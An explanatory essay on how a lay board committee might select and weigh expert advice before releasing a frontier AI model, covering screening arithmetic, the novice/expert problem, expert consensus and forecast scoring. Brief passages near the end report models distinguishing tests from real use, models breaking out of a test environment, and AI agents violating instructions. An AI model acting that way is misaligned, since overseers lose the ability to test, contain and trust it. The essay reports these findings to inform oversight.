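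In *The Politician and the Judge*, Maskin and Tirole (2004) ask when the public should give up the power to dismiss an official. They compare decisions made by the public, by a politician who faces re-election, and by a "judge", meaning any official whom the public can't remove. If the public won't learn in time who was right and the politician cares a lot about staying in office, she always picks the popular option, even when she knows better. A judge uses her expertise but may not share the public's aims. For example, if the public would guess right 70% of the time, and 80% of potential judges share its aims and know the answer, the public does better with a judge even if the other 20% always choose wrongly.

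Maskin and Tirole add that if an official has to work to find the answer, a politician is less likely than a judge to bother, because she may pander regardless of what she finds. They conclude that judges should make highly technical decisions. The committee could apply this by giving its adviser a single fixed term that it can't renew or cut short. It would be unable to remove a bad adviser, but that matters little if it couldn't identify one anyway.

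### Yes men

It is easier to pander to a boss than to a large electorate, because an employee can often find out what the boss thinks. Canice Prendergast's 1993 paper *A Theory of "Yes Men"* analyses the consequences. In its model, a manager who has no objective measure of a worker's findings compares them with her own. This gives the worker a reason to investigate, since careful people tend to reach similar answers. But if he has some idea of what the manager believes, he also has a reason to move his report towards it. The more his pay depends on agreement, the harder he works and the less honestly he reports, so a firm that needs honest reports may prefer to pay him a flat salary.

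Competition for the job can also lead experts to tell a principal what she already believes. *Sequential Solicitation of Costly Information* (Shen, 2025) studies a principal who has some information of her own, asks several experts for recommendations, and then hires one of them to carry out his recommendation. If the experts think she trusts her own information too much, they have an additional reason to agree with her. If she is overconfident enough, they may stop giving honest advice even when investigating takes almost no effort or money. Shen's modern example of an overconfident principal is Hewlett-Packard, whose leaders bought the software company Autonomy for $11 billion in 2011, despite warnings that the price was inflated, and wrote down $8.8 billion within a year.

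Shen finds that consulting enough experts can solve the problem, and that the principal should approach them one at a time without telling them what the others said. The committee's members should also not share their opinions until the adviser has reported. That may be hard if they have already said in board meetings that they want the release to go ahead.

### Who becomes an expert

A lay overseer can choose an expert only if someone has already acquired the expertise. In *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty ask why civil servants would acquire knowledge that is useful only in their present job. Other employers won't pay for it, so the main reward for learning it is being able to improve policy. "Zealots", who care about policy, will learn it if they expect to keep their jobs and have some discretion over what the government does, but "slackers",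 who don't care about policy, won't.

A government that wants expertise may have to give discretion to people whose aims differ from its own. If an overseer overrules her adviser too readily, her next adviser may not bother to learn anything useful.

People who spent years studying catastrophic risks from AI before the work paid well probably cared about those risks more than most people did. The committee will therefore struggle to hire someone with deep knowledge and no strong views.

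### The arithmetic of screening

Suppose 1,000 people apply to be the committee's adviser and 10% of them are competent. In the interview, 80% of the competent applicants pass, and so do 30% of the others. Then 80 competent and 270 incompetent applicants pass, so someone who passes has only a 23% chance of being competent.

A second, independent interview with the same pass rates leaves 64 competent people and 81 pretenders, which raises the competent share to 44%. This gain depends on the interviews being independent. If the second interviewer asks the same questions as the first, anyone who bluffed through the first interview will bluff through the second, and the share stays near 23%.

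| Screening of 1,000 applicants | Competent people who pass | Pretenders who pass | Chance that a pass means competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One interview | 80 | 270 | 23% |
| Two independent interviews | 64 | 81 | 44% |
| One interview, after pretenders learn it | 80 | 630 | 11% |
| Two interviews, after pretenders learn them | 64 | 441 | 13% |

The last two rows assume that pretenders have learned what the interviewers like to hear, so 70% of them pass each time. An interview is then little better than choosing an applicant at random, which would give a 10% chance of competence. Repeating the interview barely helps. Credentials lose value in the same way if people can get them without the skill.

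Improving the pool may be easier than improving the interview. If 20% of the applicants were competent, a candidate who passed one interview (before pretenders learned how to pass it) would have a 40% chance of being competent, nearly as good as after two interviews with the original pool. But the pool may be poor for reasons the committee doesn't control. Caselli and Morelli (2004), in *Bad politicians*, point out that less able people give up less income when they go into politics, so they are more likely to run, and voters may have few good candidates to choose from. The same applies to an adviser's job if it pays much less than a frontier developer would. Higher pay might attract better applicants, though it would attract pretenders too.

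### How well lay people choose

A 2005 study in *Science* suggests that voters choose partly by appearance. Alexander Todorov and colleagues showed people photographs of the two leading candidates in American congressional races and asked which one looked more competent. They left out answers from anyone who recognised a face. The candidate most people picked had won about 72% of the Senate races and 67% of the House races. In one experiment, people saw the photographs for only one second, and their choices still predicted 68% of Senate races.

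Random guessing would give 50%, so these are large effects. But the study doesn't show that faces decided those elections, since parties may put up more impressive-looking candidates where they expect to win. It also doesn't show whether the winners were actually less competent than the losers. For the committee, the findings matter mainly for interviews, where appearance and manner can influence people who have little else to go on.

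Comparisons of elected and appointed officials are closer to the committee's problem. In 2013, Alexander Whalley published a study of city treasurers in California, who manage their cities' debts. Some cities elect their treasurer and others appoint one. Whalley used local referendums on switching to appointment to separate the effect of the selection method from other differences between cities. He found that appointing the treasurer cut a city's borrowing costs by 13% to 23%.

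Most city councillors are lay people in debt management too, so the result suggests that a few lay people who can interview candidates and check references choose better than thousands of voters who have little reason to follow the contest. This is encouraging for a board committee, which resembles a city council much more than an electorate. However, councillors can look up borrowing costs every year, and appointed treasurers may also behave differently because their employers can see that figure. The committee has no comparable figure for safety.

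In a 2016 study of New York towns, Michael Sances found that electing property assessors, who set the house values on which tax bills depend, made the tax more favourable to owners of expensive homes. Most people find it hard to notice mistakes in assessment, and the owners who gain most from a low assessment have the strongest reason to pay attention. A lay body that the public chooses may similarly end up serving whichever group understands the subject best.

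Besley and Stephen Coate found in 2003 that household electricity prices were lower in American states that elected their utility regulators than in states where politicians appointed them. They argue that voters choose a governor on many issues, so electricity has little influence on the result, whereas an election for regulator is mostly about prices. The finding is evidence that elections can align an official's aims with those of voters, but not that elected regulators are more skilled, because low prices could reflect either good regulation or too little spending on maintenance.

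Maskin and Tirole describe a similar pattern among judges. Besley and Abigail Payne found that people bring more employment-discrimination cases in states where judges face re-election, and they attribute the difference to judges' incentives rather than to the kind of person who becomes a judge. Incentives and selection are hard to separate in all the comparisons above. A change from election to appointment alters both who gets the job and what they must do to keep it, so the committee can't tell from these studies how much of the difference comes from better selection.

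Amanda Goodall studies whether organisations do better when their leaders are experts in the core business. In a 2011 study of about 300 highly ranked American hospital departments, she found that quality scores were about 25% higher in hospitals run by physicians than in those run by professional managers. The study compared hospitals at a single point in time, so better hospitals may just attract physicians who want to lead. Her earlier work on 55 research universities is stronger on this point because it follows them over time. Universities that appointed more highly cited scholars as president tended to improve their research performance afterwards.

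Goodall's results suggest that expertise at the top is worth having. They say less about how to find it, because medical degrees and citation counts already narrow the field in hospitals and universities. The science of evaluating frontier models is too new to have an equivalent of the medical degree. (Whether the board itself needs expert directors is a separate question.)

### Whether money can buy expertise

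John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in his 2020 essay *What Money Cannot Buy* that people can't buy expertise if they can't tell it from noise. If a thousand people claim to have a cure and one of them does, a rich patient can pay any or all of them and still not know whose medicine to take. His example in a later essay, *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, is Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774. That same year, a dairy farmer protected his wife and children from the disease by infecting them with cowpox. The king could have afforded any treatment, but he was surrounded by people offering worthless ones and had no way to recognise the farmer's.

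History also gives a reason to doubt the argument. An older method, inoculation with material from a mild case of smallpox, had been available in Europe for about 50 years. In the 1720s, James Jurin, the secretary of the Royal Society in London, collected figures showing that roughly 1 in 50 people died after inoculation, against about 1 in 6 people who caught the disease naturally. Anyone who could compare two fractions could use those figures without knowing medicine. Louis XVI had himself inoculated within weeks of his grandfather's death.

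Lay buyers can judge experts by their track records if somebody counts the results, and people can be paid to do the counting. This method works less well for catastrophic AI failures, because there are too few cases to count.

Lay overseers can also pay for tests that are easier to mark than to pass. Suppose a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look the same to him, and a friend says she can see a difference. He puts the balls behind his back, decides at random whether to swap them, then brings them out and asks her whether he did. If she is bluffing, her chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so he can verify a skill that he will never have himself.

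The committee could similarly pay a specialist to plant a serious fault in a set of test results, then ask each candidate to review them. Azrieli describes a related method for checking supervisors, proposed by the economist David Rahman, in which the principal secretly tells a worker to shirk and punishes the supervisor if he reports that the worker did his job. If 80% of competent candidates find the planted fault and only 10% of pretenders do, then finding it raises the chance that a candidate is competent from 10% to 47%, slightly more than passing two interviews does. Pretenders would also find it harder to learn to pass this test than an interview, as long as the fault is different each time.

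However, these tests only cover faults that somebody already knows how to plant. An adviser might find every planted fault and still miss a new kind of danger, or fail to tell the committee that the company has tested for the wrong thing. Wentworth's argument is much stronger for that kind of judgement. The committee can probably buy a competent check of the company's existing tests, but is much less likely to be able to buy a reliable opinion on whether those tests cover the risks that matter.

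### Choosing the selectors

The planted-fault test already depends on another expert, the specialist who designs it. More generally, the committee could appoint a selector, such as a senior academic, to choose the adviser. But it must then recognise a good selector, and if it hires someone to help with that, it must recognise a good judge of selectors, and so on.

The extra step helps little unless good selectors are easier to recognise than good advisers. Suppose a good selector picks a competent adviser 90% of the time, and a bad one does so 10% of the time, no better than chance. If the committee uses two interviews to choose its selector from a pool as poor as the original one, it has a 44% chance of getting a good one. Its chance of getting a competent adviser is then 0.44 × 0.9 + 0.56 × 0.1, or about 45%, hardly better than if it had chosen the adviser directly.

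Now suppose half of the possible selectors are good, perhaps because the committee considers only people who have run large research groups for many years. With one interview, the committee has a 73% chance of choosing a good selector, and so a 68% chance of getting a competent adviser. The regress stops being a problem once it reaches a choice lay people can make reasonably well. For example, they may be able to find out whether someone's former students and staff have done well, even if they can't follow her research.

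Selectors can be biased as well as incompetent. A scientist may recommend her friends or people who share her opinions. In frontier AI, many of the best-qualified selectors have worked for a developer, own shares in one or hope to get research money from one. The committee could ask three selectors with different connections to name candidates separately, and interview anyone whom at least two of them name. But agreement is weaker evidence if all three have named the most famous person in the field.

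The committee's own computer scientist may be most useful at this stage. She can't estimate the avoidable risk, but she could probably tell when a candidate's explanation of a test makes no sense, or when he has avoided a question. If her presence cut the share of pretenders who pass an interview from 30% to 10%, it would help as much as the planted-fault test. Her colleagues would still be relying on her judgement, but on a question much closer to her speciality than the release.

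## Weighing expert testimony by outward signs

Whoever the committee hires, it will hear experts contradict each other. Suppose its adviser thinks the new model has a serious flaw that three more months of work would fix, and a professor invited by the chief executive disagrees. The members can't check the claim themselves, so they can only look for second-order evidence, which is evidence about who is reliable rather than about the question itself.

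In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that lay people who rely on experts do so blindly. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave this problem its usual name, the novice/2-expert problem, and offered a more hopeful answer. A novice usually lacks an expert's reasons for a belief, but she may have other reasons to think that one expert's case is better than another's. Similarly, a juror who didn't see a crime can judge between two eyewitnesses by finding out which of them was there and how well each can see.

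### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence laypeople can use to judge experts: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Someone who wants to mislead a lay audience can fake every one of these.

The members can't judge most steps in a technical argument, but they can watch how the argument goes. If the adviser answers all of the professor's objections and he answers none of hers, she probably knows more. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority. He warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor guide to it, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can produce them without knowing the subject.

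Thomas Grundmann, in a chapter also called *Experts*, gives the example of a German television talk show in January 2019, on which two professors argued about whether small amounts of nitrogen oxides from diesel cars harm people. Dieter Köhler, a chest specialist who thought the danger exaggerated, was quick and had common sense on his side. Heinz-Erich Wichmann, an epidemiologist, awkwardly cited numbers and studies. Köhler came across as slightly more convincing, but only Wichmann had done research on nitrogen oxides, and the great majority of specialists agreed with him.

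Credentials are other experts' judgments that the holder knows the field. Even genuine credentials can mislead if they come from the wrong speciality, as Köhler's title of professor did. An industry can also create its own credentials by founding institutes and awarding prizes.

Reputation can mislead even when no one cheats. In *Track Records*, Alice Huang simulated a community of scientists who estimate how often a coin lands heads. Each tosses the coin once per round, and everyone can see exactly how accurate everyone else's past predictions were. In one version the scientists form their beliefs alone, while in the other they also give varying weight to the average opinion of those with the best records. The scientists who listened to each other ended up less accurate, and their reputations were a worse guide to who was right, because they converged too early on the opinions of a few people.

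Interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, and company-funded ones only 5% of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the drugs were poor and that every good drug got a favourable report. Then a poor drug would get a favourable report 24% of the time from a nonprofit's study and 90% of the time from a company's. A favourable report would be about four times as likely for a good drug as for a poor one if a nonprofit paid for it, but only 1.1 times as likely if a company did. (The real gap may be partly innocent, since companies may pay for studies mainly of drugs that already look promising.)

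Interests are also easy to hide. Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall describe how the tobacco industry funded genuine research, including work on rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. The industry gained friendly scientists this way, and their findings were true but drew attention away from smoking.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Almost nobody today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A person who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't. An expert can still fake a good record by making vague predictions, or by making many and publicising only the ones that came true, so a record is better evidence if somebody wrote down all the forecasts beforehand and scored them afterwards.

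### When agreement counts

The remaining source is agreement, and its value depends on where the experts got their opinions.

Suppose the committee starts with odds of 1 to 10 that the model has the flaw, a probability of about 9%. Each expert would report the flaw 80% of the time if it existed and 20% of the time if it didn't. An expert is therefore four times as likely to report the flaw when it exists as when it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of 4. The committee multiplies its odds by 4 for each independent expert who reports the flaw.

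| Who reports a flaw | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| One expert | 4 to 10 | 29% |
| Two independent experts | 16 to 10 | 62% |
| Five independent experts | 1,024 to 10 | 99% |
| Five experts who repeat one source | 4 to 10 | 29% |

If the other four experts would have repeated the first one's opinion whether or not it was true, the committee learns nothing new from them. This can change the decision. Suppose fixing the flaw would cut the chance of a serious failure by 0.2 percentage points, and the committee's threshold for delaying release is an expected cut of 0.1 points. At 99%, the expected cut is almost 0.2 points, so the committee should delay. At 29%, it is less than 0.06 points, so the committee should release.

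Counting the experts on each side is more misleading when they disagree. Suppose five experts who share one source report a flaw, and two who each ran their own tests report none. A committee that treated all seven as independent would multiply its odds of a flaw by 4 five times and divide them by 4 twice, and conclude that a flaw is 86% likely. The five reports should count as one because they share a source, which makes the correct probability about 2%.

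Experts needn't be completely independent for their agreement to count as evidence. Goldman requires only that the second expert be more likely to agree with the first when he is right than when he is wrong. She meets this condition if she ran her own experiment, or if she started from his reasoning and looked hard for mistakes, because she might have found one. The committee should ask each expert what she did before she agreed.

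In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (2007) gives a qualified defence of siding with the majority of experts. He argues that what he calls the non-independence principle, that an opinion adds nothing if it merely depends on one the novice has already counted, isn't true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it needs an illegitimate assumption. But he thinks the principle points to something important, which he explains using economists' work on information cascades, in which people copy those who chose before them and ignore their own evidence.

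One reason followers can matter is that they may have chosen their leader well. Suppose the committee thinks the original source is equally likely to be a good expert or a bad one. A good expert reports a flaw 70% of the time when there is one and 10% of the time when there isn't. A bad one reports a flaw 10% of the time either way. On average, the source is 4 times as likely to report a flaw when there is one as when there isn't, the same ratio as before. Now four people each study the source's past work and decide separately whether to follow it, which they do 80% of the time if the source is good and 20% of the time if it is bad. If all four follow, the committee can be nearly sure that the source is good. The ratio rises to almost 7, and the probability of a flaw rises from 29% to 41%.

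This is consistent with Goldman's formula, since followers like these are more likely to agree with the source when it is right. But it shows that "they are only repeating what she said" isn't always a reason to ignore people. The gain is limited, though, because even a million such followers could only convince the committee that the source was good, and one good source still leaves the probability at 41%.

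### Anderson's criteria and the climate example

Elizabeth Anderson's *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) sets out criteria that anyone with a high-school education and a web browser could use. Three of them concern the expert and one concerns the field.

- Expertise. She ranks people in eight levels, from lay people, through scientists in other fields and researchers who publish in this one, up to the field's leaders. Testimony deserves more weight at each step, and much more at the top three.
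- Honesty. Bad signs include conflicts of interest, past fraud, cherry-picked data and repeated misrepresentation of opponents.
- Epistemic responsibility, which means answering to other people who know the subject. Someone fails here if he avoids peer review, or repeats a claim after others have publicly refuted it without responding to the refutation.
- Consensus. Lay people can look for reviews of the published research, surveys of experts, and statements by leading scientific bodies. Before a consensus exists, Anderson advises them to suspend judgement. Afterwards they should accept it despite a handful of dissenters.

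Laypeople can apply the test for repeated claims without knowing any science. In Anderson's example, a critic of evolution says that there are no transitional fossils, a palaeontologist describes a series of them leading to modern whales, and the critic says again that there are no transitional fossils. Anyone can see that he hasn't replied to the palaeontologist, so he fails the test. He would have passed if he had replied, wrongly, that two of the animals were reptiles.

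Anderson applied the criteria to climate change, using little more than Wikipedia and its links. A 2004 review found that 75% of papers endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, the other 25% took no position, and none rejected it. In a survey, 97% of climatologists who actively published on the subject agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. Opponents had a petition with about 31,000 signatures, but only 1,400 signers claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject. When *Scientific American* sampled 30 of those 1,400, it found one active climate researcher.

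The information was easy to find, yet in a 2010 Gallup poll only half of Americans thought most scientists believed warming was occurring, down from 65% in 2006. Anderson blames misleading news reports, the separation of people with different politics, and a tendency to judge experts by whether their conclusions suit one's values. Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed climate experts. When the expert said warming was a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values called him trustworthy and knowledgeable, but only 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values did. When the same expert said the risk was low, the figures were 51% and 86%.

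Board members who want the release will presumably also judge its supporters to be more expert. As a simple precaution, the committee can decide how much weight each expert deserves, based on their work and financial interests, before it learns what any of them recommends.

### The sceptical case

The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (*Erkenntnis*, 2024) that these criteria fail when people most need them, because a novice who is really unsure whom to trust would need expertise to apply them well. He accepts that they are the right criteria and that people already use them.

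He finds problems with the signs on Goldman's list. A well-prepared debater will usually outshine a real expert, so a novice has to understand the science to judge the arguments properly. Agreement among experts counts as evidence only if they are independent enough, and critics of a consensus will call it groupthink. To answer them, a novice would need to know how much scientists in that field ought to rely on each other. Some reliance is healthy, because most papers have several authors who can't repeat each other's work, and the right amount differs even between branches of one discipline. Consulting meta-experts doesn't help much either, since people who disagree about the experts will usually disagree about who is qualified to judge them.

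Track records have a similar weakness. A driver can tell that her new brake pads work, but not whether she needed them. In public controversies, people often dispute the record itself. For example, researchers still disagree about whether the 2008 recession raised or lowered the death rate, even though deaths are among the easiest outcomes to count.

Conflicts of interest are also hard to judge, because each side accuses the other of having them. Levy thinks climate scientists are far less compromised than industry lobbyists, but doubts that a novice could establish this alone. Many scientists depend on grants, and all of them care about prestige. People often reply that overturning a consensus would make a scientist famous, but Levy answers that it would take years of work and the cooperation of many laboratories, which a dissenter might struggle to get. Credentials don't settle lasting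 disputes either, because experts on both sides have excellent ones.

Levy also argues that when outward signs clearly favour one side, people notice and the dispute ends. The disputes that last are therefore mostly those where the signs are unclear, or where someone has worked to make them unclear.

Levy compares the novice with an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who passes judgement in a field outside her own. If an eminent physicist is unreliable about epidemiology, a lay person deciding which epidemiologists are sound can hardly do better. According to Levy, people use the criteria for judging experts to extend trust they already have. For example, whether they trust a professor from a leading university depends on whether they already trust such universities. Anderson thinks citizens could judge experts well but often don't bother, whereas Levy thinks most people already do about as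 well as they can. He would rather change their surroundings so that the signs of reliability they already follow become more accurate.

### Replies to the sceptic

Levy agrees that the criteria filter out some bad testimony, but he denies that people whose trust was misplaced to begin with can use them to correct it. This is less of a problem for a board than for a citizen who trusts nobody. The board's members already have some well-placed trust, for instance in the national academies of science, and extending it to a new case is useful.

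Grundmann's answer is more hopeful but still relies on prior trust. He rejects debating skill as a sign of expertise and thinks track records are rarely usable. He advises lay people to look first for membership of the scientific community, which selects for training, competition and criticism when it works properly. They should then follow the view most scientists in the field share, and stop following it if they learn that the community has broken its own rules, for example by excluding dissenters or tolerating fraud. Levy would object that dissenters always claim to have been excluded. But journalists and courts can sometimes investigate such a claim without settling the science.

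Choosing between two answers is also easier than producing one. Levy concedes in a footnote that choosing may take less expertise, because the chooser can build on the experts' points of agreement. Sometimes a dispute depends on something a lay person can check. A few weeks after the German talk show, the newspaper *taz* found mistakes in Köhler's arithmetic, and he admitted them.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans question the sharp line between expert and novice. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), they distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss it competently with the people who do it. Collins had spent decades talking to physicists who study gravitational waves, without doing any of their physics. In a test reported in 2006, he and one of the physicists answered the same questions in writing,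 and nine researchers in the field tried to tell whose answers were whose. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist.

Collins and Evans also think that ordinary social experience lets people make some judgements about experts, such as noticing that someone has an obvious stake in the answer or keeps changing his story. Levy notes that if everyone has this kind of expertise, a lay person who judges a technical dispute is another trespasser, someone judging outside her own area of expertise. That seems right if she uses her social experience to decide whether the model has a flaw, but much less so if she uses it to decide whether a witness dodged her question.

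Interactional expertise would help the committee more, but acquiring it takes far more time than most directors have. The computer scientist could start by spending a day a week with the safety team. She would learn which questions its members find awkward, though she might also come to share their assumptions.

A board has another advantage over the citizens in Levy's examples. It can ask a follow-up question and insist on a written answer, or require the professor and the adviser to say exactly which test result they interpret differently. A television viewer can't do any of this. (Formal debates in front of lay judges take the idea further.)

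### Applying the signs to frontier AI

Frontier AI is a hard case for all of these criteria. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on the methods behind today's models. Bengio and Hinton have warned that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, and LeCun has dismissed the idea. All three are at the top of Anderson's ranking, so credentials don't help a layperson choose between them. It also isn't obvious that building neural networks makes someone an expert on the effects of those networks on society.

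In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The researchers were far from agreeing on the size of the risk, but a lay reader can fairly conclude that more than a fringe of them are worried.

Anderson's advice to suspend judgement until there is a consensus doesn't help the committee, because both release and delay are decisions. The committee has to act on a probability, even a rough one.

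Anderson's test of epistemic responsibility also needs adjusting. Much of the best evidence about frontier models is inside the companies that build them, and their employees may be unable to publish it. She counts it against experts if they refuse to share data "for no good reason", but a developer can have good reasons. Publishing its model's answers about growing a virus, for example, might help someone grow one. Lay overseers can't easily tell a good reason from an excuse, but they can ask whether the company showed the data to any outsiders in confidence.

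Independence is a bigger problem. UNRIC's *AI explained*, a United Nations guide, points out that developers carry out many safety assessments themselves. Ten outside professors who read the same company results are better than one, since any of them might notice a mistake, but they are all limited by what the company's tests can detect. Suppose the tests detect the flaw 80% of the time if it exists, and give a false alarm 10% of the time if it doesn't. If the results are clean, the committee's probability that the flaw exists falls from 9% to about 2%. It can't fall any further, however many experts confirm the results, until somebody runs a different test.

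Many leading experts work for developers and own shares in them. They also have the most experience with the newest models, so ignoring them would be a mistake. Drug-company studies suggest giving these experts' reassurances little weight and their warnings more. An engineer who advises delay when it will cost her money is probably sincere. A company's own warnings are harder to interpret, because calling a model dangerously capable also advertises it.

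Critics have interests too. A researcher may depend on donors who worry about catastrophe, or have built a reputation on predicting it. Others work for a rival that would gain from the delay. People who think the risks are exaggerated may have careers invested in that view. Opposing interests don't necessarily cancel out. The committee could ask each expert who pays her, what result would change her mind, and when she last changed it in public. A prepared witness can answer all three well, but the members can check some of the answers.

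### Two attempts to state what experts agree on

Since 2025, two international groups have tried to summarize what the evidence supports, roughly as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for governments.

The 30 countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio led the 96 experts who published the first edition in January 2025 and the more than 100 who published the second on 3 February 2026. According to the blog Dear Hueman (2026), the second edition's central finding is that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than the safeguards meant to contain them. Two weeks after publication, the blog complained that the report hadn't made a single front page.

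The 2026 edition helps lay readers partly by separating what its writers think the evidence shows from what experts still dispute. The writers judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, but were improving in relevant ones. They also found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. Experts still disagreed about how likely a future loss of control was.

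If the professor tells the committee that the model behaved well in every test, a member can ask how he knows that it didn't recognise the tests. She doesn't have to understand the methods to see whether he has an answer. But the judgement about current systems dates from February, and OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July, so a reader should check the date of any consensus in this field before relying on it.

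The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. According to UN News (2026), its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and their role is scientific rather than regulatory. Its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. They released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and a fuller one is due in 2027.

Ressa said that the panel included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This makes the report's contents a cautious minimum. The committee can give a lot of weight to a warning that 40 people from 37 countries agreed on, but the omission of a danger is only weak evidence against it, because the members may just have disagreed. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI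 governance* (2026), panel members themselves warn that governments that wait for conclusive evidence may lose their chance to act.

dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* reports a UN panel's warning that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. The panel also found that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. So a board shouldn't be too reassured if its chief executive says that no government has objected to a release.

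The committee shouldn't treat the two groups as independent witnesses, because Bengio helped lead both and they reviewed much of the same research. But members of each group could object to a draft, which makes them more like Goldman's critical checkers than followers of a guru. The second group's agreement therefore adds some evidence, though much less than 40 separate opinions would.

Neither group estimated the risk from the invented company's model, or how much three more months of work would reduce it. If the chief executive says that the model will certainly follow its instructions, the members can use these reports to reject the claim. But if he says that waiting would reduce the risk by only 0.02 percentage points, they can't use the reports to check whether he is right.

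## Testing experts by their forecasts

The committee can't check the chief executive's estimate directly, but it can ask him and his critics for shorter-term predictions, record them and see who was right. Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence a novice has. But a track record is useful only if it is too long to be luck and someone who knew nothing about the subject couldn't have matched it.

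### The Brier score

The most common way to grade forecasts of yes/no questions is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The scorer counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, subtracts the forecast probability, squares the difference, and averages the squares over all the questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, one who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

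Suppose a bold forecaster and a hedger answer the same four questions.

| Outcome | Bold forecast | Squared error | Hedger's forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 60% | 0.16 |
| No | 30% | 0.09 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Yes | 10% | 0.81 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Brier score | | 0.24 | | 0.18 |

The hedger wins, even though the bold forecaster was closer to the truth on three of the four questions. Her one bad miss accounts for 0.81 of her total of 0.95.

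Four questions are too few to show which forecaster is better. If the last outcome had been no, she would have scored 0.04 and won easily. Even if her probabilities were exactly right, so that events she called 10% likely happened 10% of the time, the hedger would beat her on about 24% of such sets of four. Over 40 questions of the same kind, his chance of winning would fall below 1%.

These two people are easy to separate because they disagree a lot. Good forecasters are usually much closer together. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals from the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs over a season, but the gap was so small that two equally good teams would show one at least as large about 94% of the time.

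The Brier score also gives a forecaster a reason to be honest. If she thinks an event is 70% likely, she expects to score 0.21 by saying 70%, and 0.25 by saying either 50% or 90%. This incentive stops working if the committee keeps only the adviser with the best score, because an extreme forecast that happens to come true can beat several honest ones. The experts must also answer the same questions, since anyone can score close to zero by forecasting only near-certain events, such as sunrises.

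### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as she says they will. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain.

A well-calibrated forecaster isn't necessarily a useful one. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give an example in which it rains every second day. Someone who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated, and so is someone who predicts each day correctly with certainty. Someone who says 90% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one isn't calibrated, because it always rains when he says 90%. But his forecasts are far more useful than a constant 50%, and his Brier score (lower is better) is 0.01, compared with 0.25 for the constant forecast.

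Good calibration across many subjects can also hide errors in the most important ones. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. Events happened about as often as the platforms forecast, but the researchers found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

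If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who knows only that figure can be calibrated by forecasting a 30% chance of rain every day. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can also become calibrated in the long run, even if an opponent chooses the weather to make him miscalibrated.

The theorem has two main conditions. The forecaster must be able to choose his forecasts partly at random, and the opponent may react to past forecasts but can't know today's random choice in advance. Without randomness the forecaster loses, because the opponent can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise.

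The proof treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who decides whether it rains. If the forecaster knew the opponent's method, including the odds of any random choices, he could report the true chance of rain each day and would be calibrated. The minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory, then implies that some random way of forecasting does about as well without that knowledge.

Checking forecasts more finely can expose some ignorant forecasters, but not all. Suppose the weather alternates between two wet days and two dry days, and a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day. He is calibrated overall, and on odd and even days taken separately, but not on days that follow two dry ones, which are always wet. Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra showed that an ignorant forecaster can still pass infinitely many such checks, as long as the checks can be numbered one,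 two, three and so on. Lehrer (2001), in *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, reached a similar conclusion about a forecaster who knows which checks he faces.

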